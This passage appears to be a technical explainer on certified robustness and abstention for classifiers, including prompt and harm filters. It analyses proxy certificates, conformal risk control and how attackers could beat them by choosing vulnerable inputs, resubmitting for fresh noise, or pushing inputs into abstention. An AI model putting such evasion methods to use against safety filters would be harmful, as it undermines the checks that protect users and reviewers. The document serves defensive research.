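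wrong answers on all inputs + abstentions on ordinary inputs

Abstaining on an injected input costs nothing, so the attacker cannot raise the total just by injecting more of them.

A system that must always answer can make an error on every round, even when the rule is a single cut-off, if the attacker can choose any labels consistent with some cut-off. Suppose a score of 0.4 is known to be safe and 0.6 harmful. The attacker submits 0.5, and either answer may be wrong. Once the true label is revealed, the gap is narrower, and the attacker submits a value inside the new gap.

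The system can avoid every wrong answer by abstaining on all inputs inside the gap. An ordinary input falls inside the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier ordinary input on its side. The probability of this is at most 2/t for the t-th ordinary input. Over 10,000 rounds, the system therefore abstains on at most about 20 ordinary inputs on average, and injected inputs only narrow the gap further.

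More complex rules are harder because the region where the answer is uncertain may remain large. Goel and colleagues' algorithm therefore sometimes answers in that region, when a mistake would rule out many of the remaining rules. If the distribution of ordinary inputs is known, the algorithm's total error over T rounds is of order d² log T. For unknown distributions, they have an algorithm for classes with d = 1, whose error is of order √(T log T), and a similar one for rules shaped like boxes. With d = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are about 9 and 300, ignoring constants. In both cases, the attacker can inject any number of inputs.

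These bounds assume that the true rule belongs to the class and that every revealed label is correct, including those of injected inputs. The basic version also needs a label on every round, as ACI does. If the algorithm knows the distribution, it needs labels only for the inputs it answers, not for those on which it abstains. With a prompt filter, however, reviewers usually label the requests it defers, and nobody checks the ones it passes.

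## What a certified acceptance threshold promises

The abstention methods of Goldwasser, Goel and their colleagues work against arbitrary inputs, but only for rules much simpler than a large neural network. With a large network, an operator can instead accept a prediction only when a certificate proves that no perturbation of a given size could have changed it. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski replace this compute-intensive certificate with a confidence threshold, which they call a proxy certificate. The proxy can make false approvals, meaning that it accepts an image even though an attack has changed its predicted label. Their theorem limits false approvals to a chosen rate α, such as 5%.

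### Replacing the certificate with a threshold

The ordinary smoothing certificate is based on the label that the network gives most often to noisy copies of an image. If the network gives this label to a share p of the copies, an attack within a straight-line distance r can lower that share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The label stays in the majority as long as this bound is above one half, which requires p > Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, p must exceed 61%. To establish this with 99.9% confidence from 1,950 copies, the operator has to see the label on about 64.5% of them.

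The proxy makes the same decision from a single noisy copy.

1. Run the full certificate on a few hundred clean calibration images, which need no labels.
2. Add noise once to each calibration image and record the network's score for the predicted label.
3. Choose the lowest threshold λ at which few enough of the uncertified images score above λ.
4. For a test image, choose the label by a majority vote over 50 noisy copies. Then add fresh noise once more, and accept the label if its score is above λ. Otherwise abstain.

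Certified calibration images never count against the threshold, because no attack within the allowed distance can change the model's prediction on them. On ImageNet, about 150 of 500 images would have no certificate. To limit false approvals to 5% under attack, the operator can let at most 12 of these uncertified images score above λ.

### Worst-case losses and a tighter target

The number 12 comes from conformal risk control with worst-case losses, the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues use against attacks. The loss here is 1 for a false approval and 0 otherwise, so with n calibration cases the rule is

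λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (1 + Σ worst-case lossᵢ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) had already described a worst-case risk of this kind and noted that using it would require new computational methods. The proxy avoids most of the computation by treating the two parts of a false approval separately. The certificate on the clean image determines whether an attack could flip the label, and the smoothing limit bounds how far an attack could raise the probability of acceptance.

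Let β be the probability, over the noise, that the system accepts a clean image that has no certificate, and set β to 0 for certified images. As in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, the operator allows for the attack by keeping the average β on noisy clean images below a tightened target. For α = 5%, this target is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) = Φ(−1.925) = 2.7%

With 500 calibration images, (1 + 12)/501 is below 2.7% and (1 + 13)/501 is above it.

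The tightened target can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the system always accepts 5% of the images that lack a certificate and never accepts the other 95%. An attack can't raise an acceptance probability of 0 or 1, so false approvals would stay at 5%. The rule would still reject this threshold, because the average β is above 2.7%. A version that needs more computation avoids this problem by estimating β for every calibration image from 20,000 noisy copies and applying the limit to each image separately. At a distance of 0.5, this raised the share of ImageNet images that a vision transformer system accepted from 37.5% to 49.8%, with no extra computation at test time.

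Larger distances also require more calibration images. At r = 0.5, the tightened target is 0.41%, and the system needs at least 244 calibration images to accept anything. At r = 0.75, it needs about 1,200. The experiments used between 200 and 500, and the version that needs less computation accepted nothing at that distance.

The proof has a gap when applied to the published algorithm because it treats acceptance as a fixed function of the image. The algorithm compares λ with the score of the predicted label, and a flip changes that label. Calibration therefore checks the clean label's score, but a false approval depends on the new label's score. An operator could close the gap by counting an uncertified calibration image as accepted whenever any label scores above λ. This would probably make the system accept slightly fewer images.

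### Acceptance rates on ImageNet

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with r = 0.14, σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. The fallback version runs the full certificate on every image that the proxy rejects.

| Rule | Accepted | Accepted and correctly labelled | Model calls for the decision | Model calls including the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing certificate | 70.06% | 56.08% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 48.53% | 1 | 51 |
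| Proxy with fallback | 72.35% | not reported | 779 | 829 |

The proxy needs only one call to decide whether to accept, but the system has already used 50 calls to choose the label, so the total number of calls falls by a factor of 39 rather than 1,950. Another version uses the same noisy copy for the label and the decision, which takes one call in total. This makes the label random, so it may change when someone submits the image again.

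The fallback version accepts more images than its certificate covers. The difference is 2.29 percentage points. The proxy accepted these extra images without a certificate, so no proof rules out an attack that flips their labels.

The figure of 779 calls also seems too low. It is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of the images, but a proxy that accepts 56.11% rejects 43.89%. At that rate, the average would be about 857 calls, or 907 including the label.

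A deterministic certificate also takes only one call. LipNeXt, a large Lipschitz network by Hu and colleagues, certifies the correct label for 41.2% of ImageNet images at this distance. The proxy's 48.53% is higher, but up to 2.29 points of that may come from images without a certificate.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested the proxy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. At a distance of 0.12, they measured false approvals of 0.69%, far below the 5% limit. However, they used an attack designed to flip the label of a smoothed classifier. A stronger test would search for a flipped label that also scores above λ.

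### Errors among the accepted predictions

The 5% limit applies to the joint probability that the system accepts an image and an attack has flipped its label. An operator who acts on accepted predictions needs the conditional probability, which is the share of accepted predictions that an attack has flipped:

P(flipped | accepted) = P(accepted and flipped) / P(accepted)

With 56.11% of images accepted, the guarantee allows this share to be as high as 5/56.11, or 8.9%. An attack can also reduce the number of acceptances, which raises the limit. If the acceptance rate fell to 45%, the limit would be 11.1%.

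The difference is larger when the system accepts few inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the proxy on a language model that sorts news articles into four topics, with an attacker who inserts tokens (words or word fragments). The last two columns of the table follow from the reported rates and the 5% limit.

| Inserted tokens | Accepted by the proxy | Accepted without a certificate | Share of accepted texts without a certificate | Highest flipped share the guarantee allows |
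|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 4.5% | 6% | 7% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 4.1% | 9% | 11% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 3.7% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 3.7% | 36% | 49% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% | 100% |

With five inserted tokens, the proxy accepts fewer than 5% of the texts, so the guarantee would hold even if an attack had flipped every accepted prediction. An operator would therefore be badly wrong to read "5% false approvals" as an error rate for accepted texts. However, a text without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the model labelled all the accepted texts in the last row correctly.

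Limiting the conditional share directly is harder. To keep it at or below τ, the operator could require that the average of accepted · (flipped − τ) be at most zero, where accepted and flipped are each 1 or 0. This loss can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, so ordinary conformal risk control doesn't cover it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* gives guarantees for such losses and applies them to selective image classification, but an operator would still have to make the guarantee robust to attack.

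### When the attacker chooses the image

Under the theorem, the attacker can choose any perturbation in the ball, but the clean image must come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A proxy satisfies the 5% limit even if, for 5% of images, an attack always flips the label and the system always accepts the result. An attacker who submits only those images succeeds every time.

Finding vulnerable images may not be difficult. The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the model and the clean image, and such an attacker can run the smoothing certificate too. An attacker who picks at random from the 29.94% of ImageNet images without a certificate could succeed up to 16.7% of the time (5/29.94) without violating the guarantee. Looking at the scores would help the attacker further. In the CIFAR-10 tests at a distance of 0.12, the system accepted about 10% to 11% of images without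 a certificate when scores were between 0.66 and 0.88, just above the threshold. The rate was 0.1% for the tenth of images with the highest scores.

The attacker can also choose a class in which more of the accepted images lack a certificate. In the same tests, the share was about 6% overall, but 12% for cats and deer and under 4% for ships. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each class, but this would need a larger calibration sample and would not stop an attacker from choosing vulnerable images within a class.

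If the attacker supplies only part of the traffic, the operator can still bound the overall false approval rate. Suppose 10% of inputs come from an attacker who always succeeds, and the rest are random, possibly perturbed images. False approvals are then at most 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5% of all inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a more general bound for inputs from a different distribution, but it adds the distance between the distributions once for every calibration case. With 500 cases, a distance of 0.002 is enough to make the bound useless.

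Zargarbashi and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker does not control the distribution of clean inputs. They recommend the proxy where a limited error rate is tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets or in high-throughput content pipelines. The assumption is reasonable for an audit of data that nobody assembled to mislead the auditor, but it may fail in a content pipeline because users choose what they upload.

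### Repeated attempts

An attacker who needs only one false approval can keep trying. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability 5%, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Whether the attacker should resubmit one image or try several depends on how the vulnerability is distributed across images. If every image has a 5% chance of succeeding on each noise draw, submitting one image 20 times gives a 64% chance of at least one success. If 5% of images always succeed and the others never do, submitting one random image 20 times gives only a 5% chance. Trying 20 different random images gives a 64% chance in both cases.

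The part of this risk that comes from noise affects randomized defences in general, including RCP1. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call it the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They compared ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. Ordinary smoothing was less robust against an attacker who resubmits the same image, even with 100 noisy copies per prediction.

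Reusing noise can weaken a defence. Lucas and colleagues tested another defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Using fixed noise lowered its accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, while alternating between two noise patterns brought it back up to 83%. For the proxy, noise that the attacker can predict also invalidates the proof.

The operator could instead derive secret noise from the image itself, so that identical images always get the same answer. *ADS-C* (2026) takes a similar approach to stop people from copying a classifier through its answers. But the system would then always get a fixed set of inputs wrong. As with RCP1, an attacker could still get a new noise draw by changing one pixel.

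A lower target gives more reliable protection. If the limit is 0.25% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, whether or not the attempts are independent. At r = 0.14, the tightened target would be 0.10%, and the system would need about 1,000 calibration images before it could accept anything. The guarantee still covers only randomly drawn images, not those an attacker selects for their vulnerability.

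### Stable predictions that are wrong

A prediction can be wrong even if no attack flips it. In the ImageNet table, the smoothing certificate covers 70.06% of images, but only 56.08% are both certified and correctly classified, so about one certified prediction in five is wrong. For the proxy, the share of wrong predictions is 7.58/56.11, or 13.5%, before any attack. The share was higher for the vision transformer system. At a distance of 0.25, the certificate covered 79% of its predictions, and 30% of those were wrong.

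In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, so it is certified everywhere but almost useless. A harm classifier that confidently labels a dangerous request "safe" can likewise have a certificate for that label. The certificate then proves that small changes to the request won't change the wrong label.

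An attack like ACE can also raise confidence in wrong predictions without changing any label, so the proxy's loss is zero. Under the smoothing limit, an attack at r = 0.14 could raise the share of inputs that the proxy accepts with an unchanged but wrong label from 7.58% to as much as 12.4%. These errors are in addition to the 5% allowed for flipped predictions.

An operator with labelled calibration data could include these errors in the guarantee. The loss would be 1 whenever the system accepts a calibration image that has no certificate or whose prediction is wrong. The proof still works, because a prediction that is wrong under attack was either wrong on the clean image or changed by the attack. But 7.58% of ImageNet images fail this stricter test at the current threshold, so the system would have to accept far fewer images to reach 2.7%.

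Some researchers build correctness into the definition of a certificate. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) counts a text as certified only if every output that a toxicity classifier could give under perturbation is on the correct side of the decision boundary. This definition is useful for measuring a classifier on labelled data, but an operator can't check the condition for a new text because its true label is unknown.

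### Pointwise certificates

The full smoothing certificate and deterministic verification are pointwise, meaning they apply to each image separately. If a received image passes at r = 0.14 and the clean original is within that distance, the classifier predicts the same label for both. This holds for whichever image the attacker picks, and an attacker who submits only vulnerable images gets abstentions.

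Repeated attempts are also much less of a problem. A smoothing certificate with 99.9% confidence is wrong with probability at most 0.1% per attempt, so the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is at most 2%, compared with 64% in the earlier example. A deterministic certificate has no sampling error to exploit.

A pointwise certificate applies only within its perturbation ball. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that makes larger but smooth and natural-looking changes to an image. The altered image gets a wrong label and its own certificate, which covers the area around it. These changes are often harder to notice than the small ones that certificates usually cover.

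As Cullen and colleagues point out, a certificate gives a distance within which an image's label can't change, whether the image is clean or already attacked. It therefore doesn't show that the image is free of tampering. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to work out where to search for adversarial images, so an operator should not publish certificates with the predictions.

The software must also calculate the certificate correctly. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found an error in an existing certifier for Lipschitz networks. If the network gave every label the same score for an image, the certifier certified that image as robust at any distance. An attacker with the network's weights could search for such images. Tobler et al. confirmed this on networks for three benchmarks, including CIFAR-10.

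Finally, a pointwise certificate doesn't limit abstentions. The smoothing certificate rejects 30% of ImageNet images even without an attack. An attacker can raise that share by moving correctly classified images towards the decision boundary until they are rejected, which sends more cases to human reviewers without changing any labels.
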